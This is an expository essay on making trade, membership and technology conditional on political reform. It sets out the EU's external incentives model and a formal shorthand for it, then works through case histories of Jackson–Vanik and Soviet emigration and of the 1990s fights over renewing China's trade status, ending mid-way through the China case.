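# Trade, membership and technology in exchange for political reform: the record since Jackson–Vanik and what it implies for AI

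## How making access conditional on reform is meant to work

Under conditional access, a government or group of governments offers another government, the target, trade, membership or technology on the condition that it makes a stated political change. Two examples are the best known. In 1974 the United States Congress passed the Jackson–Vanik amendment, which withheld ordinary tariff treatment from communist economies that stopped their citizens from emigrating. In 1993 the European Union told a group of formerly communist countries that they could join once they were stable democracies with working markets. Suppliers of nuclear technology and computers have also attached political terms to their exports. Some of these offers changed what governments did, but many did not. Some writers now propose attaching political terms to advanced AI.

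### Trade status and membership

Most-favored-nation (MFN) status sounds like a privilege, but it means equal treatment: a country that has it pays the same tariffs as the supplier's other ordinary trading partners. US law dropped the phrase in 1998 and now calls the status normal trade relations. Going without it is expensive. The Congressional Research Service's *Permanent Normal Trade Relations and U.S.-China Tariffs* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, lists both sets of American rates. Laptops enter free of duty from a country with the status and at 35% from a country without it, and for wheeled toys the rates are zero and 70%. (Washington has piled other tariffs on Chinese goods since 2018, so these are base rates and not what importers actually pay.)

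The United States could offer this status because it had earlier withdrawn it. In 1951 it suspended MFN treatment for the Soviet Union and every other communist country except Yugoslavia, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Jackson-Vanik Amendment and Permanent Normal Trade Relations* (2023). World Trade Organization (WTO) rules limit the use of MFN treatment as an incentive, since members owe it to each other "immediately and unconditionally". A government that wants to attach political terms has to do so before the target country joins, or else opt out of its WTO obligations toward the new member and forgo that member's trade concessions.

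Accession conditionality is the EU's practice of admitting a country only after it meets set political, economic and legal standards. The European Council (1993), the summit of EU leaders, agreed in Copenhagen that the associated countries of central and eastern Europe "shall become members of the European Union" if they wanted to join and met the conditions. A candidate needed stable institutions that guaranteed democracy, the rule of law, human rights and the protection of minorities. It also needed a market economy that could survive competition inside the Union, and the ability to take on the obligations of membership. The Council of the European Union, made up of ministers from the member states, still holds every candidate to these same conditions.

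The Copenhagen promise had a loophole from the start, in a clause that gets less attention. The leaders named the Union's own capacity to absorb new members as "an important consideration". Candidates cannot control that capacity, so a country could meet every standard and still be told that the Union was not ready.

### Sanctions and unconditional engagement

Conditional access resembles sanctions in that one government makes another's welfare depend on its behavior. But a government that turns down an offer of access, unlike a sanctioned one, loses nothing it already had. In *EU Democracy Promotion in the European Neighborhood*, Schimmelfennig and Scholtz (2007) write that the EU withholds aid, association or membership from countries that fall short of its conditions, but generally does not punish them further.

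Whether a policy counts as conditional access or a sanction depends on what the target expected. In *The Power of Positive Sanctions*, the political scientist Baldwin defined rewards and punishments relative to the target's expectations when the attempt at influence begins. A $100 bonus is not a reward to someone who was counting on $200. By this test, MFN status is a reward for a country that has gone without it for decades and has no prospect of getting it. Non-renewal is a punishment for a country that has had the status for ten years, because it has come to count on it despite the yearly review. Trade status under annual review can therefore be seen as either conditional access or a sanction, and the two governments may disagree about which it is.

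Baldwin also noticed that promises tend to burden the government making them more when they succeed, and threats when they fail. A government that gets its way by threatening an embargo doesn't have to impose it, but one that gets its way by offering access has to grant that access when it already has the reform it wanted. Targets can foresee this, which is one reason they doubt promises.

Unconditional engagement means trade and contact with no political terms attached. Its advocates often hope that it will still bring political change, but more slowly. Schimmelfennig and Scholtz review two versions of this argument. The first comes from the sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset, who held that economic development enlarges the middle class, spreads education and softens class conflict, making richer countries more likely to sustain democracy. The second is that trade, tourism, university exchanges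 and foreign broadcasts carry ideas across borders and sometimes help a domestic opposition directly. Neither route requires rulers to agree to anything, but because the benefits arrive whatever they do, engagement gives them no immediate reason to change course.

### What a supplier can ask for

Offers differ a great deal in what they demand, and it helps to keep three kinds apart.

A narrow demand is for one limited, checkable act, such as letting people emigrate or freeing prisoners. Jackson–Vanik is the standard example. It disqualifies a country that denies its citizens the right or opportunity to emigrate, charges more than a nominal tax on emigration or its paperwork, or charges citizens more than a nominal sum because they want to leave, according to the Congressional Research Service. Outsiders can check compliance by reading the country's tax schedule and counting the people who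 emigrate.

A supplier can instead ask the target for restraint in how it treats other states or territories. In 2011 the EU made clear to Serbia that it could not move closer to membership without constructive talks with Kosovo, which had broken away from Serbia. Serbia entered the talks, and the European Commission promptly recommended it for candidate status.

A regime-level demand is a demand for changes that could remove the rulers from power, such as free elections or independent courts. The Copenhagen conditions are regime-level demands. A demand for liberalization falls between a narrow demand and a regime-level one. Liberalization is a lasting expansion of civil and political rights that may not include competitive elections.

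Regime-level demands usually threaten a ruler more than narrow ones do. A government can issue exit visas and remain in office, but it may lose a fair election. Narrow demands can also do a government serious political harm at home, as when the EU tied the opening of Croatia's membership talks to a single act, the arrest of General Ante Gotovina, a war-crimes suspect. Croatia still cooperated with the war-crimes tribunal.

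### The external incentives model

The external incentives model, the best-known account of when such offers succeed, came out of research on the EU's eastern enlargement. In *Governance by conditionality*, Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier (2004) drew together case studies from many policy areas and candidate countries and found that the spread of EU rules varied with the credibility of the EU's conditions and the domestic cost of adopting the rules. They restated the model and applied it to later cases in *The Europeanization of Eastern Europe* (2017).

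Making access conditional on reform is meant to work as a bargain. The supplier states its conditions and the reward for meeting them. The target's government weighs the reward against what it would lose by meeting the conditions, and accepts if the reward is worth more. If it refuses, the supplier withholds the reward and normally does nothing else. The offer's chance of success depends on four factors.

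The first step is to set clear conditions, though Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier treat clarity as a secondary influence. Governments want to know exactly what they must do, and vague conditions lead them to stall, do too little or take the wrong measures. They also want to know which conditions the supplier insists on, because a long list can lead a government to guess that some are optional.

Governments are more likely to reform when the reward is large and comes soon. Material gains motivate them more than praise does, and EU membership, which brings money and votes in EU decisions, motivates them more than an association agreement. A reward that is many years away is much less motivating, because the ministers whom reform would hurt may be out of office before it arrives.

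For the offer to be credible, the target must believe both that it will get nothing if it refuses and that the supplier will deliver the reward if it complies. Bargaining power strengthens the threat but can weaken the promise. The less the EU needs a country, the easier it is to believe that the EU would leave it outside, but the EU may also find reasons to delay admitting a country when it has little to gain. As negotiations advance, the EU spends money and effort preparing the candidate, which makes the promise of membership more credible and the threat of exclusion less so. Schimmelfennig and Scholtz pointed out in 2007 that the EU had not broken off accession talks with anyone since French president Charles de Gaulle vetoed British entry in 1963.

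Both the promise to grant access and the threat to withhold it are hard to believe when a supplier applies its conditions unevenly or when its member governments contradict one another. The threat is also much weaker when another state offers the same good, or a substitute, without the political condition.

The last factor is what the rulers lose by making the change, which may be an election, a coalition partner or their hold on power. Courts, ministries, parties or business groups that stand to lose may be strong enough to block the reform, and some governments lack the staff or money to carry it out. But a government sometimes wants a reform for its own reasons and welcomes an outside demand, because it can then tell opponents at home that it has no choice.

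Of the four factors, credibility mattered most in the later cases. *The Europeanization of Eastern Europe* (2019), the published version of the 2017 paper, reports the same finding for countries the model did not originally cover.

### The model in one line

The following inequality is this reference's own shorthand for the model; Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier do not write it down. The target complies when

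(q − r) × B > C

where q is the chance of being paid if it complies, r is the chance of being paid anyway if it refuses, B is the value of the reward beyond what an alternative supplier offers, and C is the compliance cost. The reasoning takes two steps. A target that complies can expect q × B, minus the cost C. A target that refuses can expect r × B and bears no cost. Complying is the better choice when qB − C is greater than rB, which rearranges to the line above.

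Suppose the reward, B, is 100 and the cost of reform, C, is 50. If the target thinks it has a 90% chance of getting the reward if it complies and a 10% chance if it doesn't, then q − r is 0.8 and (q − r)B is 80. That exceeds 50, so the target complies. Now suppose B and C stay the same, but the supplier has a reputation for both breaking its word and giving in, so that q is 0.6 and r is 0.5. Then (q − r)B is only 10, and the target refuses.

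The supplier could make the second offer work by increasing the reward, but with a gap of 0.1 between q and r, B would have to rise above 500. If q and r are equal, no reward is large enough. This happens under unconditional engagement, where the target gets the benefits either way, and also when nobody believes the supplier. If r is higher than q, a larger reward gives the target more reason to refuse. The supplier does better to widen the gap, since with B at 100, any gap above 0.5 is enough.

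An alternative supplier weakens the offer by reducing B. If a rival power offers a substitute worth 60 with no political conditions, the first supplier's reward adds only 40. Even the believable version of the offer then yields 32, less than the 50 the recipient would lose by reforming.

The shorthand obscures parts of the model. It represents unclear conditions only as a lower q or a higher r, and delay only as a smaller B. It also treats q and r as independent, although the bargaining strength that lowers r tends to lower q too. B and C must be values to the people in power. A tariff cut may enrich a country's exporters but matter little to a ruler who gets no share of the gains, whereas the risk of losing office falls directly on that ruler.

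### The problem of evidence

A government may reform after an offer without the offer having caused the reform. Smith (1997), in *The use of political conditionality in the EU's relations with third countries*, pointed out that some states may have been reforming anyway and that others may not respond to outside influence at all. A government whose compliance cost, C, is zero or less will reform with or without the offer, and one with an enormous C will refuse every offer. The offer makes a difference only to governments in between. Observers cannot see C, so they cannot tell from a reform alone whether the offer caused it. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier at first assumed that this problem did not arise, because a government with nothing to lose from a rule would already have adopted it. They later accepted that some governments use EU demands to push through reforms they already wanted.

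Countries choose whether to apply for EU membership, which makes it hard to isolate the EU's effect on reform. In *The Politics of EU Eastern Enlargement*, Plümper, Schneider and Troeger (2006) modeled that choice separately from the EU's later decision to accept. Their data supported the view that a country's level of democracy and the extent of its market reforms determined whether it applied. Applicants were therefore already more democratic and further along in market reform than the countries that stayed out, so crediting the EU with the whole difference between the two groups overstates its effect.

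Scholars have debated the same question about treaties. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005) examined whether states comply with treaties because the commitment binds them or because of the conditions that led them to sign. A reply, *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), accepted that selection bias is real but argued that a treaty can both screen and constrain. The same seems true of conditional access, where an offer can attract governments already willing to reform and still push them further than they would otherwise have gone.

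Correcting for the head start could also go too far. Mattli and Plümper (2004) argue that reform in many central and eastern European countries took the course it did because EU membership was available. If so, the offer produced part of the lead that applicants held when they applied, and subtracting the whole lead would understate the EU's effect.

Researchers have tried two ways around this. One is to control for other possible causes. Schimmelfennig and Scholtz worried that case studies of EU candidates overstate the effect of EU incentives because they leave out economic development and foreign contacts. They compared 36 countries from 1988 onward, controlling for those factors, and found that the credible prospect of membership remained a strong influence. Such controls account only for causes that researchers have measured, which do not include a government's private willingness to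 reform.

The other way is to find a benefit that varies for reasons unrelated to the recipient's politics. Carnegie and Marinov (2017), in *Foreign Aid, Human Rights, and Democracy Promotion*, used the rotating presidency of the Council of the European Union. A country receives considerably more aid when its former colonizer holds the presidency while the EU is drawing up its budget. According to the working paper's abstract, the extra aid improved several measures of human rights and governance, but the gains didn't last long after the extra money stopped. The method assumes that a former colonizer's presidency affects a country's politics only through aid, which is debatable. The study also covers only aid, and no similar rotation determines who gets EU membership or MFN status. Evidence about these largest rewards therefore has to come from individual cases, by examining what a government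 was doing before the offer and whether it changed its behavior when the terms changed.

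## Trade status for emigration: the Soviet Union under the Jackson–Vanik amendment

The Soviet Union is a good first case because the American terms changed several times between 1972 and 1975, and the minutes of one Politburo discussion of those terms survive.

Soviet citizens had almost no chance of emigrating before the 1970s. After Israel's victory in the 1967 war and the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, growing numbers of Soviet Jews applied to leave for Israel. The government responded with show trials, then changed course late in 1971, and monthly departures rose from about 200 to 3,000 by December. Freedman (1982), in *Soviet Jewry and Soviet Foreign Policy*, links the change to Henry Kissinger's surprise trip to Beijing in July 1971, which made Soviet leaders fear an American alliance with China. He also points to the demonstrations for Soviet Jews that greeted Prime Minister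 Alexei Kosygin on a tour of the West. Congress had not yet considered tying trade to emigration, so the amendment cannot explain this first big increase.

### The trade agreement and the education tax

President Richard Nixon visited Moscow in May 1972, signed the SALT I arms agreement and promised more trade. Soviet leaders wanted MFN status for their exports and loans from the Export-Import Bank, a US government agency that finances purchases of American goods. The two governments signed a trade agreement in October, but only Congress could grant MFN status.

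By then Moscow had made the agreement much harder to get through Congress. On August 3, 1972, Soviet emigration offices posted a price list for applicants with higher education. According to the Wende Museum's *The Education Tax and the Jackson-Vanik Amendment*, a history by one of the Jewish activists of the time, the charges ran from 4,500 to 12,000 rubles depending on the diploma, with thousands more for a doctorate. A young engineer earned 100 to 120 rubles a month, so even the lowest charge was more than three years' pay.

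Nobody outside the leadership knew exactly why it imposed the tax. Freedman suggests it may have wanted to placate Arab governments after Egypt expelled Soviet forces in July, to raise money for Western technology, or to keep scientists at home. Brezhnev, the party leader, reportedly called the tax a "bureaucratic bungle".

Senator Henry Jackson, an anti-communist Democrat from Washington state, took up the issue. On September 26 he asked the National Conference on Soviet Jewry, a coalition of American Jewish organizations, to back an amendment that would deny the Soviet Union tariff benefits and credits until it let people leave freely. The delegates endorsed it. Representative Charles Vanik of Ohio sponsored the amendment in the House, where more than half the members supported it by February 1973, and over three-quarters of the Senate eventually did. Buyon (2018) argues in *A Cacophony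 of Voices* that Jackson deserves most of the credit for this and that the Jewish organizations, which disagreed among themselves, played a supporting role.

Jackson opposed détente, the easing of tension with Moscow, and called SALT I a "bum deal". According to *Henry “Scoop” Jackson and the Jewish Cold Warriors* (Binyamini, 2022), he also hoped to use the amendment to obstruct Nixon's arms policy. A Soviet leader who knew this had reason to doubt that any number of exit visas would satisfy Jackson.

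### Moscow drops the tax before there is a law

Jackson formally presented the amendment in the Senate on March 16, 1973, and the Politburo discussed it four days later. Brezhnev complained that officials were still collecting the tax despite his instructions. He read out figures showing that 912 emigrants had paid about 4.4 million rubles in 1972, and another 393 had paid about 1.6 million in the first two months of 1973. "Why do we need this million?" he asked. He saw no need to repeal the tax or to issue a written order to stop collecting it, and collection stopped that week.

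This document is the most direct evidence in the Soviet case that conditional access changed what the government did. Brezhnev named Jackson's amendment as the problem and told his colleagues that many senators opposed the trade bill only because of the emigration fee. He gave up very little by dropping the fee, and he still expected large benefits from trade. But he also said that the tariff status was not really the point. He thought the amendment's supporters wanted to set the two countries against each other, and he wanted to deny them the chance.

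The government stopped charging the tax but kept its power to refuse permission to leave. Kosygin objected to releasing people the state wanted to keep, and Brezhnev agreed that academicians and even mid-level specialists should stay. Viktor Louis, a journalist who often carried messages for the Soviet authorities, told Israeli readers that the tax would "no longer be operative, although it would not be cancelled or changed."

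Nixon argued that the amendment had now achieved its purpose. Jackson disagreed because his amendment covered freedom to emigrate as a whole. He did not want to leave the matter to Soviet discretion, since the government had suspended the tax by word of mouth and could bring it back the same way. In April, Nixon warned a group of Jewish leaders that the Kremlin would not respond to protest, telling them, "You'll save more Jews my way."

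### The letters of October 1974 and the law

Kissinger, by then secretary of state, tried to settle the dispute by negotiating privately with Jackson and the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. The talks led to an exchange of letters, which Jackson's office immediately released to the press as *Letters of Agreement on Trade and Emigration Amendment for Signature* (1974).

In his letter of October 18, Kissinger reported several Soviet assurances. Moscow would not let employers fire or demote people for applying to leave, and it would put no unreasonable obstacles in their way. It would process applications in the order they arrived, without regard to religion, national origin or profession, and it would keep the education tax suspended. Kissinger also expected emigration to rise above its 1973 level, but described this as an American assumption.

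Jackson's reply was more demanding. He set 60,000 visas a year as "a minimum standard of initial compliance" and expected Moscow to let people who had handled secrets emigrate within three years of their last access. Under his terms, officials could no longer require adult applicants to get their parents' permission, or conscript people as a punishment for applying. In return, Jackson agreed to let the president waive the amendment's restrictions when doing so would substantially promote its aims.

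Moscow had not promised a number. Three days later, the White House press secretary said that Kissinger's letter contained all the Soviet assurances, according to an editors' note to Sonnenfeldt's *Message From the Counselor of the Department of State* (1974). Jackson told reporters that 60,000 was not a quota. He expected the figure to be higher because more than 130,000 people were already waiting, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *First Effects on USSR Emigration Not Expected to Be Felt*. Israeli Foreign Minister Yigal Allon congratulated Kissinger on the "successful conclusion" of the struggle, in a message reprinted in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel's Reaction to the Jackson-Vanik Amendment* (1974).

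The celebrations were premature, because on October 26 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, gave Kissinger a letter denying that Moscow had offered any assurances and claiming that fewer people now wanted to leave. In December, Kissinger told the Senate Finance Committee that it would have to take the understanding on "faith", because Moscow would repudiate any explicit claim of an agreement. According to JTA's *Gromyko Repudiates Letter of Understanding Between Kissinger and Jackson on Soviet Emigration*, he did not mention that Gromyko had already repudiated one. The Soviet news agency TASS published Gromyko's letter on December 18. The State Department (1974) replied the same day that the letter changed nothing and that no agreement on numbers had ever existed with Moscow or Jackson.

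Congress passed the Trade Act, including the Jackson–Vanik amendment, two days later, and President Gerald Ford signed it on January 3, 1975. The waiver softened the amendment's ban on MFN status and government credits, but it had to be renewed each year and depended on how the president and Congress judged the country's emigration record, as JTA later explained. Moscow could therefore get MFN status only temporarily, and each renewal would invite a public debate about its treatment of Jews. The same procedure later governed American trade with China and Romania.

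On January 14, 1975, the US government announced that the Soviet Union "cannot accept a trading relationship" on the basis of the new legislation, and the 1972 trade agreement never took effect. *Exchange of Letters Concerning Emigration from the U.S.S.R* (1975) reproduces the announcement.

### How the Stevenson amendment shrank the reward

Congress had meanwhile cut the credit it was offering the Soviet Union. Senator Adlai Stevenson III, angry at Soviet conduct during the 1973 Arab–Israeli war, won a cap on Export-Import Bank credits of $300 million over four years, with none for producing oil and gas. Only Congress could raise the cap, and Stevenson said its approval would depend on Soviet concessions in the Middle East and on arms control as well as on emigration.

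Soviet leaders had hoped for up to $40 billion to develop Siberian oil and gas. The United States had never offered that much, but the cap was less than 1% of it. In *Record of a Conversation with US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger*, Dobrynin (1974) reports telling Kissinger over breakfast on December 18 that $75 million a year was "next to nothing" between two such large countries. He added that the new laws would leave Moscow worse off than in 1972, when it could borrow from the bank without special conditions. Kissinger said his staff had failed to warn him about the credit bill. With Dobrynin listening, he telephoned Ford and suggested threatening a veto.

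Credits probably mattered more to Moscow than tariffs did. According to Freedman's trade figures, the Soviet Union bought about 1,460 million rubles' worth of American goods in 1975 and sold the United States 137 million rubles' worth. Lower tariffs might have raised those sales, but the Soviet Union had a more pressing need for loans to cover the gap.

Freedman thinks the reward (B) became too small before Soviet leaders had to decide whether it was worth meeting the condition (C). In his view, they were willing to accept Jackson's amendment as long as sizable credits came with it, and they repudiated the trade agreement when the credits disappeared.

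Two pieces of evidence suggest that the credit cap was not the whole explanation. Gromyko disowned the assurances in October, before Congress had adopted the cap. And in January 1975, when an aide to Jackson suggested raising the cap to $1 billion, Kissinger warned that this might not satisfy Moscow if the rest of the legislation stayed the same. Dobrynin (1975), in *Record of a Conversation with Vice President of the United States*, writes that he confirmed this. But both Gromyko and Dobrynin were bargaining and had every reason to hold out for more. It seems most likely that Moscow would have tolerated a quiet understanding about emigration in exchange for large credits, but Congress set a public condition and offered only small credits.

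More than 100 Soviet Jews from eight cities also blamed the credit cap for the repudiation. In a letter that JTA reported, they denied that the Jackson amendment had played any part, and they attributed the cap to high oil prices and Moscow's role in Arab oil policy. The signatories were hardly neutral, since Soviet Jewish activists had campaigned for the amendment at considerable personal risk, and they could not have known what the Politburo was thinking. Dobrynin's confidential record supports them on the importance of credits but not on the irrelevance of the amendment, because at the same breakfast he also objected to American interference in Soviet internal affairs.

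### Emigration from 1970 to 1991

The figures below are totals across the destinations that Tolts (2019) lists for each year in *A Half Century of Jewish Emigration from the Former Soviet Union*. They include non-Jewish relatives.

| Year | Emigrants (thousands) | Year | Emigrants (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 1.0 | 1981 | 9.5 |
| 1971 | 13.1 | 1982 | 2.7 |
| 1972 | 31.7 | 1983 | 1.3 |
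| 1973 | 34.8 | 1984 | 0.9 |
| 1974 | 20.6 | 1985 | 1.2 |
| 1975 | 13.2 | 1986 | 0.9 |
| 1976 | 14.3 | 1987 | 8.2 |
| 1977 | 16.8 | 1988 | 19.0 |
| 1978 | 28.9 | 1989 | 69.5 |
| 1979 | 51.4 | 1990 | 200.2 |
| 1980 | 21.5 | 1991 | 191.0 |

The series has two small gaps after 1988, neither of which affects the pattern. It covers only Israel, the United States and Germany from then on, and the American figure for 1991 leaves out people who traveled without help from the main Jewish immigrant aid society.

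### Quiet diplomacy or public pressure

JTA's *Kissinger: Congress Approval of Trade Act, Ex-Im Bank Law Showed It Didn't Understand Soviet Politics* reports a San Francisco speech in which Kissinger blamed Congress for the mid-1970s fall in emigration, charging that linking trade to it openly had "sharply reduced Soviet emigration". He added that the United States had also lost its leverage, because other industrial countries had supplied credit and technology instead.

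Emigration was high in 1973, when he and Nixon were still handling the matter privately, and low in 1975, after Congress had written the demand into law, which fits his account. But emigration had already dropped by about 40% in 1974, before the law passed. His account fits the later years much worse. The law was still in force in 1979 and 1990 and should have held emigration down if he was right, but emigration reached record highs in both years.

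Kissinger publicly blamed Congress for the low emigration numbers. But if Dobrynin's record is accurate, Kissinger and Vice President Nelson Rockefeller told him in January 1975 that Moscow should keep emigration at its current level for the time being, because increasing it would encourage the opponents of détente. They knew that this level was well below the previous year's.

His best evidence comes from West Germany. Chancellor Willy Brandt's government offered Moscow trade and better relations without a law like Jackson's, and the emigration of ethnic Germans from the Soviet Union rose from 341 people in 1970 to 4,487 in 1973. In 1975, when Jewish emigration fell by more than a third, German emigration fell only from 6,517 to 5,827, before rising to 9,791 in 1976. But this was not purely quiet diplomacy, because Brandt needed the West German parliament to ratify his treaty with Moscow,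 and Freedman thinks the Kremlin let Germans go partly to win over members of that parliament.

Jackson and the Soviet Jewry movement drew the opposite lesson, that Moscow yields to open pressure. If they were right, Moscow should have made concessions while the amendment was pending, and it did suspend the tax in 1973. It is less clear that pressure raised emigration that year, since the 1973 total was only about 10% higher than the 1972 one and emigration had surged months before Jackson made his proposal.

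Emigration did not rise in 1975, when the law was new, as Jackson's side would have expected. The law's defenders can reply that Stevenson had taken away the reward. They can also point to 1979, when support was growing in Congress for lifting the trade restrictions. That spring, Brezhnev pardoned five Jewish prisoners during a visit by an American delegation that included Vanik. The mid-1980s are harder for them to explain, because fewer than 1,000 people left in 1984 even though the law was in force and the movement was still active. Since the law stayed the same, it cannot by itself explain why emigration rose and fell so sharply.

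In March 1973, at least, private diplomacy and congressional pressure worked together. Brezhnev told the Politburo that Kissinger had acknowledged to Dobrynin that emigration was an internal Soviet matter, but had asked Moscow to "help us out somehow" because Nixon could not get the trade bill through. Kissinger made the request privately, but it carried weight because Jackson had the votes.

### Superpower relations and Soviet domestic causes

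Freedman treats emigration as a "barometer" of how Moscow saw its relations with Washington. In his account, Soviet leaders let more people leave when trade benefits and an arms agreement seemed within reach and when they feared an alliance between the United States and China. They let fewer leave when those goals receded. This account fits the peaks in emigration in 1973 and 1979. It can also explain the collapse in emigration after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, when Moscow also lost the arms treaty and much of the trade.

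In 1975 U.S.-Soviet relations were not especially bad. The two governments were negotiating another arms treaty, both signed the Helsinki agreement on European security, and their trade more than doubled. Freedman answers that the failure of the trade agreement had disappointed Moscow, while Moscow's other hopes kept emigration from stopping altogether. This is plausible, but an explanation with so many factors can fit nearly any year after the fact. Emigration also did not track trade closely. In 1981 trade with the United States rose while emigration fell by more than half.

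Freedman's encyclopedia entry *Jackson-Vanik Agreement* extends the argument to 1989–91, when Mikhail Gorbachev also wanted American trade. Better relations would explain some increase in emigration in 1990, but not why it was four times the 1979 peak.

Domestic causes explain the surge in Jewish emigration under Gorbachev. *Soviet Jewish Emigration at a Crossroads* (Heitman 1992) describes how his reforms made it easier to emigrate while the political and economic order collapsed. Jews feared that their neighbors would scapegoat them, and unprecedented numbers rushed to leave.

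Emigration may also have fallen in 1975 because the 1973 war had made Israel less attractive and the people keenest to go had already left. The most assimilated Jews made up 82% of the Soviet Jewish population but only about 36,000 of the emigrants in 1971–75, according to the Wende Museum's *Group Portrait of the Soviet Jews at the Start of Emigration*. Tolts's figures for those years add up to about 113,000, so about two-thirds of the emigrants must have come from the other 18%. That smaller group could not have sustained the pace of 1973 for long. Still, if Jackson's figure of 130,000 people waiting was anywhere near right, the state was holding back far more people than it released.

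Domestic causes explain little about the earlier peaks. Jewish emigration tripled between 1977 and 1979 and then fell steeply by 1981 because the government issued more visas and then fewer. Nothing that happened inside the Soviet Union changed the number of Jews who wanted to leave by that much.

Until the late 1980s the Soviet state rationed exit, so the emigration totals mainly reflect how many people it was willing to let go. By 1990 it had largely stopped rationing, and the totals reflect how many people wanted to leave. Heitman notes that many Jews who could have left in 1990 and 1991 chose to stay. The surge of those years is therefore poor evidence of American leverage, though supporters of the amendment often cite it as proof of success. The amendment may have been one of Gorbachev's reasons for easing the restrictions, but the number of people who left does not establish whether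 it was.

Freedman's account is the best general guide to the years when Moscow rationed emigration, and it allows for the amendment having had some influence. Moscow used emigration to get several things from Washington, and the amendment helped make Washington willing to offer concessions in return for it. Direct evidence that the threat of the amendment influenced the Politburo exists only for the emigration tax. Some historians doubt that the amendment had much effect on emigration policy at all, and Binyamini cites Geoffrey Levin as one of them.

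### How narrow the demand was

The demand was narrow as written, but it grew in negotiation. By October 1974 Jackson wanted limits on conscription, secrecy rules and parental consent, and he insisted that his list was not complete. He also expected applicants to be able to communicate by telephone, telegraph and mail so that Americans could verify compliance. Stevenson then tied credits to Soviet foreign policy as well. The Soviet government could reasonably wonder whether meeting one condition would only lead to more.

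Even the longer list did not require Soviet leaders to share power. It did affect their control over jobs and information, and free emigration risked a loss of scientists and a quarrel with Arab allies. These risks were real, but the leadership limited them by choosing whom to release.

The Soviet government also kept emigration separate from political and religious freedom at home. As the number of exit visas climbed toward a record in 1979, it sent Yuri Orlov, who monitored Soviet compliance with the Helsinki agreement, to prison for seven years and tried the Jewish activist Anatoly Sharansky for treason. It released a few famous prisoners, some in exchange for two Soviet spies, but the crackdown continued and antisemitic propaganda increased. Freedman concludes that Western pressure did far less for Jews who wanted to practice their religion in the Soviet Union than for those who wanted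 to leave.

Letting people leave may even have made the country easier to govern. Freedman suggests that when the Soviet government let more than 2,000 Jews leave in 1969, it may have hoped the emigration movement would die down once the movement's leaders had gone. Lasting liberalization came only under Gorbachev, who made free emigration part of much wider reforms.

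## Whether the threat to withhold is believed: China, Romania and Poland

China had held MFN status since 1980, so by Baldwin's test Americans were threatening a punishment when they began talking in 1990 about taking it away. American companies and shoppers would have borne part of the cost.

If the target still refuses when the deadline passes, a supplier that carries out its threat loses some of its own trade and gains mainly credibility for future threats. If its leaders value that credibility less than the trade, they will back down, and a target that can work this out has little reason to comply. This is true even when the target would lose far more than the supplier, because the target has to judge only whether the supplier will accept its own loss.

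### The renewal fights of 1990–92

In 1989 President George H. W. Bush recommended the yearly renewal of China's most-favored-nation trade status three days before the army's crackdown around Tiananmen Square, yet nobody in Congress introduced a resolution to stop the renewal. According to Dumbaugh (1998), in *China's Most-Favored-Nation (MFN) Status*, members were angry that Bush had secretly sent senior aides to Beijing and had vetoed or waived their measures on China, and by 1990 they had settled on the renewal as a way to put pressure on both the Bush administration and the Chinese government. The House voted to end China's status in 1990, 1991 and 1992, but the Senate never did.

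The more serious bills kept the status for the time being and attached human rights conditions to the following year's renewal. Congress passed two of them, and Bush vetoed both in 1992. The House voted to override him by 357–61 and 345–74, but the Senate fell six votes short of two-thirds the first time and seven short the second.

American diplomats found this quarrel useful because they could tell the Chinese that Bush needed concessions to keep enough senators on his side, according to Jarrett (1996), in *Profits or Principles?*, an essay for the National War College. In this period China signed agreements on intellectual property and prison labor and promised not to sell certain missiles to the Middle East, but it conceded much less on human rights. Dumbaugh found that Chinese leaders consistently failed to make gestures, such as freeing some of the Tiananmen demonstrators, that would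 have helped Bush in Congress.

### The executive order of May 1993

During the 1992 campaign, Bill Clinton had accused Bush of coddling dictators. After he took office, his assistant secretary of state for East Asia, Winston Lord, worked out a compromise with the two leading sponsors of the conditions bills, Senator George Mitchell and Representative Nancy Pelosi. Clinton renewed China's status for a year and set terms for renewing it in 1994 in an executive order, the White House's *Conditions for Renewal of Most Favored Nation Status* (1993).

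Two of the terms were mandatory. Renewal had to promote free emigration, as Jackson–Vanik already required, and China had to be complying with its 1992 agreement on goods made by prisoners. The secretary of state also had to determine whether China had made "overall, significant progress" in five areas:

- taking steps to begin adhering to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights
- releasing and accounting for people held for nonviolent political or religious expression
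- treating prisoners humanely, for example by letting in international humanitarian organizations
- protecting Tibet's religious and cultural heritage
- permitting foreign radio and television broadcasts into China

The mandatory terms were narrow. The other five came closer to demanding liberalization, but none mentioned elections, and the order didn't define how much progress counted as significant.

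Former officials were still arguing about the order six years later, at a roundtable published as *China Policy and the National Security Council* (Daalder and Destler 2001). Robert Suettinger, an intelligence officer at the time, said that the order's purpose was to satisfy domestic critics and that nobody had really examined whether it would work. Lord replied that many members of Congress had wanted to revoke the status at once or impose much heavier conditions, and that China could have met these. Some of the China scholars the government consulted had thought so too.

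With Clinton as president, Beijing could no longer count on a veto. Jarrett points out that, for the first time, a failure to agree might have forced a president to revoke China's trade status. Yet Beijing believed the threat less than before because it could see how divided Americans were.

### The trade at stake

China exported $31.5 billion worth of goods to the United States in 1993, nearly a third of its total exports. Losing MFN status would have raised the average American tariff on those goods from about 7.5% to about 45%, according to Dumbaugh. Jarrett cites a World Bank estimate that the exports might fall by as much as 96%.

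American exports to China came to $8.8 billion, almost double the 1990 figure. Clinton said they supported 150,000 American jobs, and a business group said 200,000. Revocation would not have affected these exports directly, but China had threatened to retaliate in kind. Retaliation would have hurt a small number of companies that knew exactly what they stood to lose. China was Boeing's biggest single customer, and in May 1994 it was reportedly within weeks of ordering another 50 aircraft for $5 billion. Political prisoners in China had the most to gain from a firm American position, but they had no representative in Congress.

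Business groups that had relied on Bush's vetoes spent the year after the order campaigning against it. They concentrated on California, which Clinton needed for re-election, and in April 1994 the heads of more than 400 Californian companies wrote to him. According to The American Prospect, industry gave members of Congress estimates of the jobs at risk in each district. Jim McDermott, a Democrat from Boeing's home city of Seattle, got 105 other House members to sign a letter supporting renewal. In *Extending MFN to China Is the Right Thing*, Bob Dole of Kansas, the Senate Republican leader, called renewal critical for wheat and aviation (Dole 1994).

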